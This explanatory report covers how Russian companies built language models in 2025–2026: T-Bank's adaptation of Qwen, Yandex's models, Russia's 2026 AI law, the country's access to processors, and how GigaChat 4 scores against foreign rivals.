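A new tokeniser can also damage a model, since the network has never seen the new tokens. The Gen-T team tested for this by training two 8-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with each tokeniser. On MERA, a broad set of Russian-language tests, the model with the new tokeniser scored 57.4% and the model with the original scored 56.0%. One coding test accounts for the whole difference, and the model with the new tokeniser did much worse on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. The experiment is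 good evidence that the change did no general harm, but not that it made the model more capable.

### Continuing the training

For T-pro 1.0, T-Bank used standard continued pretraining. It trained Qwen2.5 on about 100 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, largely Russian, and then on another 40 billion that mixed such text with instructions. Developers normally include some English during continued pretraining because a model trained only on new material tends to lose earlier skills. They also use a low learning rate, which limits how far each update moves the weights.

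For T-pro 2.0, the team dropped raw text and trained Qwen3-32B on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, a stage they call midtraining. About 49% of the tokens were Russian, 36% were English and 9% were code, and the rest were parallel texts in Russian and English. Reasoning tasks and mathematics together made up half of the data. The questions came from public collections, web forums, real conversations and synthetic tasks, and the team had a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, rewrite the final answer in every example.

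The team chose this recipe by experiment. They trained one model on 40 billion tokens of instructions only, and another on the same number of tokens with some web pages, encyclopedia text and code mixed in. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, translated into Russian, the instruction-only model scored 67% and the mixed one 60%. On the 2025 questions, they scored 63% and 47%. Differences on several other tests were only a point or two, which is weak evidence because the team ran most of those tests once.

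The team suggest that heavily trained models are harder to improve with more general text. Qwen3 had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so another few billion from ordinary web pages would have added little new information. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the instructions resembled the tests and contained answers from a much stronger model.

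The training loss fell steeply over the first 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, so the network seems to have learned its new vocabulary early. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the whole stage took about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Alibaba's pretraining of the same network took about 7 × 10²⁴, roughly 900 times as many. Starting from Alibaba's network therefore avoided a large amount of computation, which matters to a company that cannot easily buy processors.

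### Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers

The next stage used a smaller and much cleaner collection, which T-Bank has published as T-Wix. The team began with 14 million instructions from open datasets, mostly in English. They removed duplicates, balanced subjects and difficulty levels, and threw out the weakest tenth of each dataset.

They then measured how much each instruction helped the model predict its answer, using the ratio

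loss(answer | instruction) / loss(answer alone)

A ratio well below 1 means the instruction makes the answer easy to predict, so the model has little to learn from the example. A ratio above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, usually because the two do not match. The team kept examples with ratios between 0.7 and 1. About 468,000 examples passed all the filters, and the team translated most of them into Russian.

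For each instruction, DeepSeek V3 or the larger Qwen3 wrote eight answers, and the team kept the best. To choose it, they trained a reward model, a version of Qwen3-32B that gives each answer a single score *r*. The training assumes that answer *a* beats answer *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. The team gathered the training pairs through knockout tournaments between answers from different models. A knockout among 16 answers needs 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

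The team then trained T-pro on about 30,000 further examples of step-by-step reasoning in Russian. To select them, the team had the teacher and the half-trained T-pro each answer every question eight times, and scored all 16 answers with the reward model. The team discarded questions that T-pro consistently failed, because a model learns little from seeing solutions to problems far beyond its ability. They also discarded questions on which the scores varied widely.

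The last training stage was direct preference optimization (DPO) on 100,000 instructions. T-pro wrote 16 answers to each, and the team paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, so the model learned from its own mistakes. The team did no online reinforcement learning and did not specifically train the model to use software tools. They expect T-pro 2.0 to use tools about as well as Qwen3-32B, or slightly worse.

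Foreign models were used at nearly every stage. Qwen supplied the starting weights, the reward model, the tagger that sorted the data, and many of the answers. DeepSeek supplied most of the other answers. Russian engineers handled selection and testing, and did a good deal of careful work on the tokeniser.

### What T-Bank gained over Qwen

These are the Gen-T team's scores for the two models, in per cent, with step-by-step reasoning switched on wherever the test allows it.

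| Test | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MERA (Russian language and knowledge) | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| ruMMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| Arena Hard Ru (difficult open requests) | 84.0 | 91.1 |
| WildChat Hard Ru (real Russian users' requests) | 59.6 | 72.6 |
| T-Math (Russian school olympiads) | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| AIME 2024 in Russian | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| AIME 2024 in English | 80.8 | 76.5 |
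| GPQA Diamond in Russian (graduate-level science) | 60.6 | 59.1 |

T-pro 2.0 writes better Russian answers than Qwen but reasons about equally well. Its lead on T-Math is four of 331 problems. Its lead over Qwen in conversation is largest without step-by-step reasoning, where it scored 76.4% on WildChat Hard Ru and Qwen scored 51.9%.

DeepSeek models scored both conversation tests, and T-pro had been trained partly on DeepSeek's answers, so the scores may have been biased towards a similar style. That bias is less likely to explain the gain on MERA. T-pro 1.0 showed a similar pattern when compared with its own base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its model card on Hugging Face, *T-pro-it-1.0*, lists 62.9% on MERA, compared with 57.8% for Qwen, and a slightly lower score than Qwen's on one of the programming tests.

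T-Bank sped up T-pro by adding a draft module, a single extra layer that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check, much as multi-token prediction does in GigaChat. With the module, T-pro generates text on average 1.85 times as fast as without it, and a little over twice as fast on mathematics and code, where the next token is easier to guess. Anyone could train such a module for Qwen, but the public demonstration runs T-pro with the module next to Qwen without one, which exaggerates T-pro's speed advantage.

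The only speed advantage from adapting the model to Russian comes from the tokeniser. It uses 24% fewer tokens for encyclopedia text, so the model writes the same text about 1.3 times as fast. On the instructions in T-Wix, where Qwen's tokeniser did less badly, the model is about 1.2 times as fast.

### Moscow State University's cheaper method

Ruadapt, a project at Moscow State University, concentrates on the tokeniser. Its researchers give the model a vocabulary better suited to Russian and start each new token's vector at the average of the vectors for the old pieces it replaces:

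*e*(new) = ( *e*(piece 1) + … + *e*(piece *m*) ) / *m*

They then train mainly these vectors on Russian text, leaving most of the network alone.

The developer would normally have to repeat all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant next. In December 2024, Mikhail Tikhomirov and Daniil Chernyshev of the project proposed a way to avoid this. The original developer has usually published both a base and a chat version of the model. They compare the vectors of tokens that the old and new vocabularies share to estimate how fine-tuning changed them, apply the same change to the new Russian vectors, and put the result into the chat version. This is feasible for a university because it needs neither a large collection of instructions nor a long training run.

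Ruadapt's results depend on the starting model. By T-Bank's measurements, the Ruadapt version of Qwen2.5-32B beat the original on MERA, 61.5% to 57.8%. The Ruadapt version of Qwen3-32B scored slightly below its original on MERA and well below it on the Russian version of AIME 2024, 57.5% to 70.6%. Changing the vocabulary may disrupt Qwen3's long chains of reasoning more easily, and T-Bank's 40 billion tokens of further training may have repaired damage that Ruadapt's lighter method left. T-Bank is a competitor, but it also published unflattering numbers about its own model. The Ruadapt project describes its method as applicable to practically any language, so a Persian developer could use it without changes.

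### Yandex's changes of course

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Starting weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | Random | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion | Random | Open, Yandex's own licence |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | February 2025 | About 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | Yandex's servers only |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | 235 billion | Foreign, probably Qwen3 | Yandex's servers only |
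| Alice AI Search Pretrain | September 2026 | 35 billion | Random | Open |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | September 2026 | 80 billion | Random | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Yandex trained YaLM 100B on 1.7 terabytes of text for 65 days, using 800 Nvidia A100 processors, according to immers.cloud. When it published the weights in June 2022, few developers had released a model that large. The release drew attention from researchers and let competitors use the model for free, including commercially. Yandex did not publish the weights of another language model for more than two and a half years, and sold access to its later models through its cloud business.

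Yandex released model weights again with YandexGPT 5 Lite, but on more restrictive terms. It trained this 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Featherless' *yandex/YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025) describes a first stage of 15 trillion tokens, 60% of them from web pages, and a second stage of 320 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and educational text. Yandex used its own licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B License 2025* classes as proprietary but free of charge. The licence allows up to 10 million output tokens a month, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). At 500 tokens an answer, that is about 670 answers a day, enough for a trial or a small company's help desk. Yandex could attract developers this way without giving large customers a free substitute for its cloud service.

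Yandex started from a foreign base model instead for the larger model of the same generation, YandexGPT 5 Pro. Its engineers wrote at the launch that they had initialised the model with the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and then trained it further on Yandex's own data. This gave the company a strong model sooner and left its processors free for other work, but it could no longer claim to have built its best model from scratch.

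Yandex went further in October 2025 with Alice AI LLM, the model behind its voice and chat assistant, Alice. According to *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a page in a directory of language models, Yandex started from open-source weights and then ran full pretraining and fine-tuning on its own data. The directory does not name those weights, but the model's size strongly suggests that they came from Qwen3. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Alice AI LLM 235 billion parameters, the same number as the Qwen3 model that T-Bank used as a teacher. Alibaba had released that Qwen3 model six months before Alice AI LLM, under a licence that would have let Yandex keep a model built on it closed.

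Yandex sold this model to businesses, and in May 2026 it added a cheaper one, Alice AI LLM Flash. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) reports that Flash cut processing costs to almost a fifth of earlier models' costs, and that Yandex aimed it at text and document work, which makes up about 60% of business requests. A company serving this demand has good reason to care more about the cost of each answer than about where the base model came from.

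### Starting from random weights again

In September 2026 Yandex published two models it had trained from scratch. Alice AI Search Pretrain, released on 11 September, is the base of the model that writes short answers above Yandex's search results. Its encoder reads the retrieved pages, and its decoder writes the answer from the encoder's output. Both parts use a mixture of experts, so only about 600 million of the 35 billion parameters are active for each token. Computerra's *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс собственную языковую модель* (2026) reports that more than 49 million people a month use these answers. Yandex's most widely used generative product therefore already runs on weights the company trained itself, although its best-known assistant was built on foreign ones.

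Alice AI Foundation LLM followed on 21 September, with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Yandex released only a base model. CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) describes it as an experiment to test design choices for a future reasoning model that will let Alice carry out tasks for users. This time the licence was Apache 2.0, with no monthly limit.

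Training from scratch forced Yandex to rebuild its data, because a model with random weights starts with no knowledge. Someone who starts from Qwen inherits its general knowledge and can concentrate on what it lacks, such as Russian history or law. Yandex doubled the share of factual web pages and added rewritten versions of text from across the whole corpus, which it had previously done only for selected sources. Darth Sahara reports that this rewriting added about five percentage points on HardMultiQA, Yandex's test of less common facts.

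The main stage used 17.5 trillion tokens. Two further stages extended the context to 256,000 tokens, and a final stage added reasoning problems and records of models carrying out tasks. For mathematics, Yandex kept about one in 140,000 web documents, which left 27 billion tokens.

The new model beat Alice AI LLM in 75% of comparisons, with about a third of its total parameters. By training from scratch, Yandex could choose its own licence, keep a record of everything the model had learned from, and stop depending on Alibaba's release schedule. It also gave up the large amount of computation already built into an existing base model. By the usual rule of thumb, the new model's main pretraining stage took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If Alice AI LLM did start from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, it built on about 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training by Alibaba, some 15 times as much. The newer model's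 win therefore owes a lot to better data and a further year of published research, and does not prove that starting from scratch is the better method.

Its size raises the same question as that of Alice AI LLM. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, also has a version with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. For this model, however, Yandex states that it used no outside weights, so it more likely followed a published design, as Sber did with DeepSeek's. Both models' weights are public, so comparing a few matrices would settle the question.

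Sber called Yandex's new model compact, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026). The description was self-interested but fair, since the GigaChat model Sber had released in July had more than five times as many parameters and nine times as many active ones. A model with fewer active parameters is also much cheaper to run, which matters more to a search company with tens of millions of users than to a bank that wants to publish a flagship model.

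### The rule that companies defeated

While Yandex was training these models, the government was deciding which models should count as Russian. An early version of its AI bill would have required approved models to be created only by Russian citizens and trained only on data of Russian origin. The oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the retailer Wildberries & Russ and industry associations objected.

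Antipov (2026), in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, reports their warning that the rule would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. They also said that all Russian developers used foreign components and open datasets, and that there was not enough openly available Russian text to replace them. The percentages come from companies that wanted the rule dropped, but the point about data is easy to confirm. Sber's first open GigaChat was trained mainly on English text, so the rule would have excluded it too, although officials now present GigaChat as the most Russian model.

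In June 2026 the government produced a shorter bill, with 13 articles instead of 21. The new bill was meant mainly to support Russian developers of large models and no longer to regulate AI as a whole. It dropped the requirements on data origin and citizenship and replaced the category of "trusted" models with "sovereign" and "national" ones.

### Sovereign and national models

The Duma passed the bill on 8 July, the upper house approved it on 17 July, and President Putin signed it on 26 July 2026. The law applies to large foundation models. According to mskagency.ru's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ*, such a model has at least one billion parameters, performs many different intellectual tasks about as well as a person or better, and can serve as the basis for other software. The parameter threshold is low enough that T-lite and YandexGPT 5 Lite both clear it. Yandex's search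 model does too, because the definition counts all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones.

A Russian legal entity must develop any sovereign or national model, and the model must process requests and store data in Russia. The developer of a sovereign model has to carry out every stage of development itself and be able to reproduce the whole cycle. A national model may include openly licensed foreign components. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) quotes Roman Kuznetsov of the digital ministry, who gave GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one.

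These examples suggest that officials care mainly about where a model's weights were first trained. A sovereign model must contain only domestic components. Read strictly, that rule would exclude GigaChat, which uses DeepSeek's network design, and almost any other modern model, since developers everywhere train with open-source software from American companies. Synthetic data is a harder case, because a developer that trained new weights on text written by Qwen could not reproduce the full cycle without a foreign model. T-pro is easier to classify because it is derived from Qwen, which limits it to the national category.

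Alice AI Foundation LLM could move Yandex up a category. The state outlet RT has already called the model sovereign, in *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026), but that description has no legal effect. The prospect of legal status may have encouraged Yandex to train from scratch, but a run of this size takes months to prepare, so the company had probably committed to it before the text was signed.

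Both kinds of model must also conform to Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. It is difficult to test a language model against such a list, because the model can give different answers to slightly different questions. Developers will probably rely on fine-tuning and on filters around the finished service. For open weights, the requirement can bind only the version the developer publishes, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it again to change its answers.

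### What developers get in return

Goncharuk (2026) reports in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* that, under the law, training Russian models on publicly accessible material does not infringe copyright. This removes a legal risk for developers collecting Russian books, articles and web pages, but it does not increase the amount of such material.

State data could have a larger effect. The law gives developers of sovereign and national models access to it, according to Life.ru's *Путин подписал закон о разработке и внедрении ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Government archives hold large amounts of Russian text that no foreign laboratory can collect. Under the June bill, the government was to agree the rules for training on federal information systems with the FSB, the domestic security service, which is unlikely to grant access freely. The same bill let the government decide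 where each category of model may be used, a power that could matter more than any subsidy. If ministries had to buy sovereign models, Sber would gain a protected market from which T-Bank would be excluded.

Military and security uses may follow separate rules, because the law allows special terms for defence, policing, diplomacy and public administration to be set by the president or by other federal laws. The army or the FSB could therefore use an adapted Qwen model even if civilian ministries could not.

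Much of this still depends on secondary rules. Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, called the law a framework, and the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) reports that the government was to write the regulations to implement it. Volodin added that the Duma would return to the main provisions before the end of the year. The June bill scheduled some provisions to take effect on 1 September 2026 and most on 1 March 2027. On that timetable, Yandex and T-Bank have until spring 2027 to learn how the law will affect their use of foreign base models.

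## What Russian developers can train, and how their models score

Russia's AI law reserves its top category for models that Russian companies train themselves, but no Russian factory makes the processors needed to train them. *GigaChat Family* cites the cost of computing as the main reason so few Russian-language foundation models existed by 2025. Sber has since trained GigaChat 4 with about half the computation at which European law presumes a model poses systemic risk. The model fixes short programming problems about as well as the best American model of a year earlier, but does much worse on long ones.

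### Processors bought before the war

Sber and Yandex built their best-documented computing clusters before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Three Yandex machines and two Sber machines appeared in the November 2021 edition of Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Yandex's three contained about 3,800 Nvidia A100 processors. Sber's two had 792 A100s and 1,200 of the older V100s, slightly more than Duo:Uno's count. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and both companies have said little about new processors since.

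Sber's instructions for running GigaChat 4 suggest that the company has GPUs newer than the A100. Antipov reports that its developers demonstrate the smaller GigaChat 4 on a single H100, the A100's successor. They also specify H100s for the flagship, so at least some people in Russia can probably get them.

### How newer processors arrive

The largest known route ran through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from customs records, that the Mumbai drug company Shreya Life Sciences had sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers between April and August that year. The shipments were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 a server. Each server holds eight processors, so if all the processors were H100s, about 8,900 H100s reached Russia in five months. The records list two Russian trading companies as the buyers but do not identify the final users. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya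 within days of the report.

That closed one supplier's route, but another trader could set up a similar one. A Russian company can also rent processors abroad through an intermediary, which leaves no customs record in Russia.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. Huawei's Ascend processors can train large models, but Chinese laboratories want more of them than Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Ascend also needs different software from Nvidia's, so a developer has to rewrite and retest parts of its training program. Ascend is more practical for running finished models, because the programs are simpler and a failure does less damage.

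Russia's own chip industry is much further behind. Mikron, the country's leading chipmaker, mass-produces chips with a 90-nanometre process, which the world's leading factories introduced in the early 2000s. Nvidia's A100 uses a 7-nanometre process. Russian firms have designed more modern general-purpose processors, but depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped supplying the firms in 2022.

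### A fraction of one per cent

Nobody outside these companies knows how many processors they have, but public figures allow a rough estimate. In sixteen-bit arithmetic, an A100's peak speed is about a third of an H100's, and a V100's is about an eighth. By this measure, the five machines of 2021 equal about 1,600 H100s, and adding the servers from India brings the total to about 10,500.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that all the Nvidia processors in use at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Russia's known stock would have been about 0.3% of that. World capacity has since grown several times over, so Russia's share has fallen unless it has bought processors at the same pace. In Epoch's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the documented computing power and China had 15%.

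Spending figures make a much larger hidden stock unlikely. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) quotes a forecast by Denis Filippov, who heads an AI subsidiary of the telecoms company MTS. He expected the Russian business and government AI market to reach 170 billion roubles in 2025, with hardware making up 70% of sales. At the price of the Indian shipments, that hardware spending, about $1.4 billion, would buy about 42,000 processors if customers bought no other hardware. The forecast may leave out some of what Sber and Yandex buy for themselves, but a single Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in 2024.

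### What the known hardware can train

As a rule of thumb, training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The network does one multiplication and one addition to predict the token, then about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training GigaChat 4, which has 41 billion active parameters, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for every 10 trillion tokens.

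| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8 billion | 15.3 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 11–14 trillion | 2.4–3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 28 billion | about 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GigaChat 4 | 41 billion | 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

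The rule leaves out the compute for fine-tuning, failed runs and generating synthetic text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If Sber generated its 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, that took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 15% of the compute used to train GigaChat 3 Ultra.

DeepSeek reports that it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million processor-hours, using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections between processors. At the same efficiency, pretraining GigaChat 4 would take about 4 million processor-hours, or 81 days on a cluster of that size. The cluster would draw about 3 megawatts, including cooling, so electricity is a minor obstacle at this scale.

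Sber's older machines could not have trained GigaChat 4 in time. Even running without interruption at 40% of their peak speed, its 792 A100s would have needed about 19 months, and Sber released the model only four months after its predecessor. Yandex's A100s, by contrast, could have trained Alice AI Foundation in a little over two weeks at 20% of peak speed. If most of those machines still work, Yandex may not have needed smuggled processors to return to training models from scratch.

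### Two thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models have extra testing and reporting duties. Training GigaChat 4 took about half that amount. Sber could have exceeded the threshold by training the same network on 41 trillion tokens.

American developers use more compute, but perhaps less than outsiders assumed. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be less than about 20 times the compute used for GigaChat 4.

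If one company had all the processors from the Indian shipments and could connect them into one efficient cluster, it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five and a half weeks. Reaching 10²⁶ would take just over a year, and the company could train nothing else in that time. A Russian developer could therefore probably train one model on the scale of a recent American one, but it would finish late and have little computing power to spare for experiments beforehand. American companies have much more computing power and use much of it for such experiments, which is how they find better training methods. Comparing only final runs therefore understates their lead.

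### What GigaChat 4 cost

Three days before the release, Vedomosti reported that outside experts estimated the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4–6 billion roubles, or about $50–75 million.

The experts' estimate is too high for the final training run alone. DeepSeek priced processor time at $2 an hour when it gave the cost of V3, and at that rate GigaChat 4's 4 million processor hours would cost about $8 million, or 650 million roubles. Buying 2,048 processors at the price of the Indian shipments would cost about $69 million, or 5.7 billion roubles, which is within the experts' range. Adding a year or two of salaries, data and failed experiments to the cost of the final run would also bring the total within that range. Either way, Russia's largest bank can easily find the money, and the supply of processors is the tighter limit.

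### GigaChat 4's scores

Sber measured all the scores below, in per cent, including those of its rivals.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.89 | GigaChat 3.5: 64.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 71.26 | Mistral Large 4: 77.78; GLM-5.3: 71.67; DeepSeek V4.1: 61.80; GigaChat 3.5: 30.30 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.40 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.34 |
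| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 23.91 | DeepSeek V4.1: 43.42 |

The exam result points to a weakness in difficult knowledge and reasoning. More parameters would probably not fix it, because V4 Flash, part of DeepSeek's smaller line, has 284 billion parameters, about 40% of GigaChat 4's total.

Sber's publicity relies on composite scores, which hide these differences. ITWeb gives GigaChat 4 a score of 85 for programming and 87 for general tasks, where it ties with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The programming score is higher than the model's results on all three coding tests in the table, so Sber must have rescaled the results or given most of the weight to easier tests.

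The choice of rivals also makes the flagship look stronger. Sber compared it with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, but Faisal points out that Sber left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which are among the strongest open-weight models. No outside evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November, two days after its release.

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new generation does. This software, often called a harness, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and decides when to stop. In July, Sber's model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reported scores of 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using two simple public harnesses. Sber's November report lists 64.7% and 30.3% for GigaChat 3.5. Part of the difference may come from the reasoning version of 3.5 that Sber released in between. The July card also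 lists 44.8% on SWE-bench Verified for DeepSeek V3.2, while DeepSeek had reported 73.1% with reasoning switched on.

### Why long tasks are harder

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a project's files and a description of a bug, and writes a change to the code. Automatic tests check whether the change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. A typical correct fix changes only a few lines. In a longer test such as DeepSWE, the model has to make many connected decisions, and an early mistake can spoil the later work.

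Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If it never repairs a mistake, it finishes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success at each step | 20-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.7% | 94% | 74% |

The numbers of steps are only illustrative, but the first row is close to GigaChat 4's scores on the two tests, and the last figure is close to DeepSeek's score on DeepSWE. A difference in reliability that is barely noticeable in a short conversation can halve the success rate on a long project. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so that skill matters too, and the longer test measures it better. According to ITWeb, GigaChat 4 can work for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps, but DeepSWE is a better guide to how often it produces working software.

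Part of the gap may be due to models having seen some of the solutions in training. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified date from 2023 or earlier and their solutions are public, so any large collection of code from the web is likely to include some of those solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 for this reason and because some of the test's automatic checks reject correct answers.

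GigaChat 4's results fit this explanation. Faisal reports that it scored 80.82% when answering at once and 80.89% when reasoning first, a difference of less than one problem in 500. Reasoning should help with unfamiliar bugs, but it would help less if the model had already seen many of the answers, or if most of the problems it still failed had faulty checks. GigaChat's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also more than doubled in one generation. This is evidence that some of the improvement is real, because that benchmark is newer and requires the model to act on the results of its commands.

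### Tests in Russian

The clearest advantage Russian developers claim is in handling the Russian language. According to ITWeb, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian dialogue, and its closest rival, Qwen 3.5, scored 82. This is a modest lead over a Chinese model that Alibaba did not build specifically for Russian.

The main public test is MERA, which Russia's AI Alliance runs. Sber belongs to the alliance, and staff from Sber's technology arm helped design the test. Developers run MERA on their own models and submit the answers for marking. For example, the entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on MERA's coding test lists the GigaChat team as the submitter. It also lists a single A100 GPU, which could not hold a 702-billion-parameter model, so that machine probably just sent the questions to Sber's servers.

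*GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that Sber's GigaChat 3.1, from March, scored 71.2% on the text version of MERA, while GigaChat 3.5, from July, scored 67.3% despite being much better at coding. Both beat DeepSeek V3.2, a strong foreign model, which scored 61.7%. T-Bank reported 66.0% for its much smaller T-pro 2.0, only slightly below GigaChat 3.5, although the two companies may have used different versions of the test. For everyday Russian, adapting a Chinese model appears to bring most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

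According to the same model card, GigaChat 3.5 did hardly any better than DeepSeek V3.2 on open-ended requests in Russian. They scored 69.5% and 69.3% respectively on the Russian version of Arena Hard, in comparisons with GPT-5's answers. GigaChat's lead was larger on RubQ, a test of factual questions in Russian, where it scored 81.0% and DeepSeek scored 78.3%.

Yandex's strongest claims are also about factual knowledge. It told CNews that Alice AI Foundation LLM beats larger open models and answers better in Russian than many foreign equivalents, especially on facts that interest Russian speakers. This is plausible because Yandex chose the training data for this purpose. Alice AI Foundation is a base model, so its results cannot be compared with GigaChat 4's scores for carrying out tasks.

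By March 2026, Sber had passed Yandex in small models but was still behind Alibaba. In the model card that Necent copied, Sber's GigaChat 3.1 Lightning averages 51.2 points on two tests of conversation, compared with 14.1 for YandexGPT 5 Lite and 58.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is seven months older than Lightning. Lightning uses less than half as many parameters per token as the Qwen model, so it takes less computation to run, though it needs more memory.

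### How many months behind

In September 2025 bne IntelliNews reported that leaders of Russia's AI industry put the country about six months behind its global competitors, though they did not say on which test. GigaChat 3.1, a later flagship model from Sber, scored 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, by Sber's own measurement. Anthropic had reported 49% for a Claude model in October 2024, so on that test the lag was well over a year.

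GigaChat 4's lag can be estimated by counting the months from when a rival first reached its score on the same test, give or take about a point, to 26 November 2026. The rivals' scores below are those their developers reported at release, except GLM-5.3's, which Sber measured.

| Test | First open Chinese model at that level | Lag | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
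| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax-M2.5, 80.2%, February 2026 | 9 months | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%, November 2025 | 12 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5.3 or earlier, 71.7% | probably under 10 months | GPT-5.3-Codex, 77.3%, February 2026 | 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Kimi K2 Thinking, 23.9%, November 2025 | 13 months | Grok 4, 25.4%, July 2025 | 16 months |

The upper limit for GLM-5.3 rests on its name, since Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and version 5.3 presumably came later.

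On these tests, GigaChat 4 is about 9 to 13 months behind the best Chinese open-weight models and 10 to 16 months behind the American frontier. GigaChat 3.5 has a similar lag. It averages 60.1 across 15 tests on its model card, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025 and the final one in December, seven to ten months before GigaChat 3.5.

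The lag would probably be longer if measured on long projects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than doubles GigaChat 4's score on DeepSWE, but converting that gap into months would require scores from older models on the same test. New features have arrived even later. *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (Dexter, 2026) presents Sber's first flagship reasoning model, GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, as an answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini, which were released in January and April 2025. Sber released its model in September 2026, 17 to 20 months after them.

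The method understates the lag for two reasons. Developers can train specifically for a well-known test, and they have had more time to do so if the test is old. American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Even so, the lag on coding has shrunk considerably since March, probably because Sber introduced online reinforcement learning and started training its models to carry out tasks.

### Few downloads abroad

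So far, few people outside Russia seem to use these models. The page for GigaChat 3.5 showed 1,308 downloads in a month. In March 2026, ai-sage's GigaChat 3 collection showed monthly downloads of 595 for the 702-billion-parameter preview and about 4,000 for the 10-billion-parameter model. Popular Qwen models get millions of downloads a month. Large models have fewer users because few organisations have the hardware to run them, but the small GigaChat runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

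These counts are a poor measure of foreign use. Hugging Face does not publish downloads by country, and it counts requests for files, so one automated system can add thousands. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a hundred servers counts once. Many Russian customers use GigaChat through Sber's service, and the counts exclude that use.

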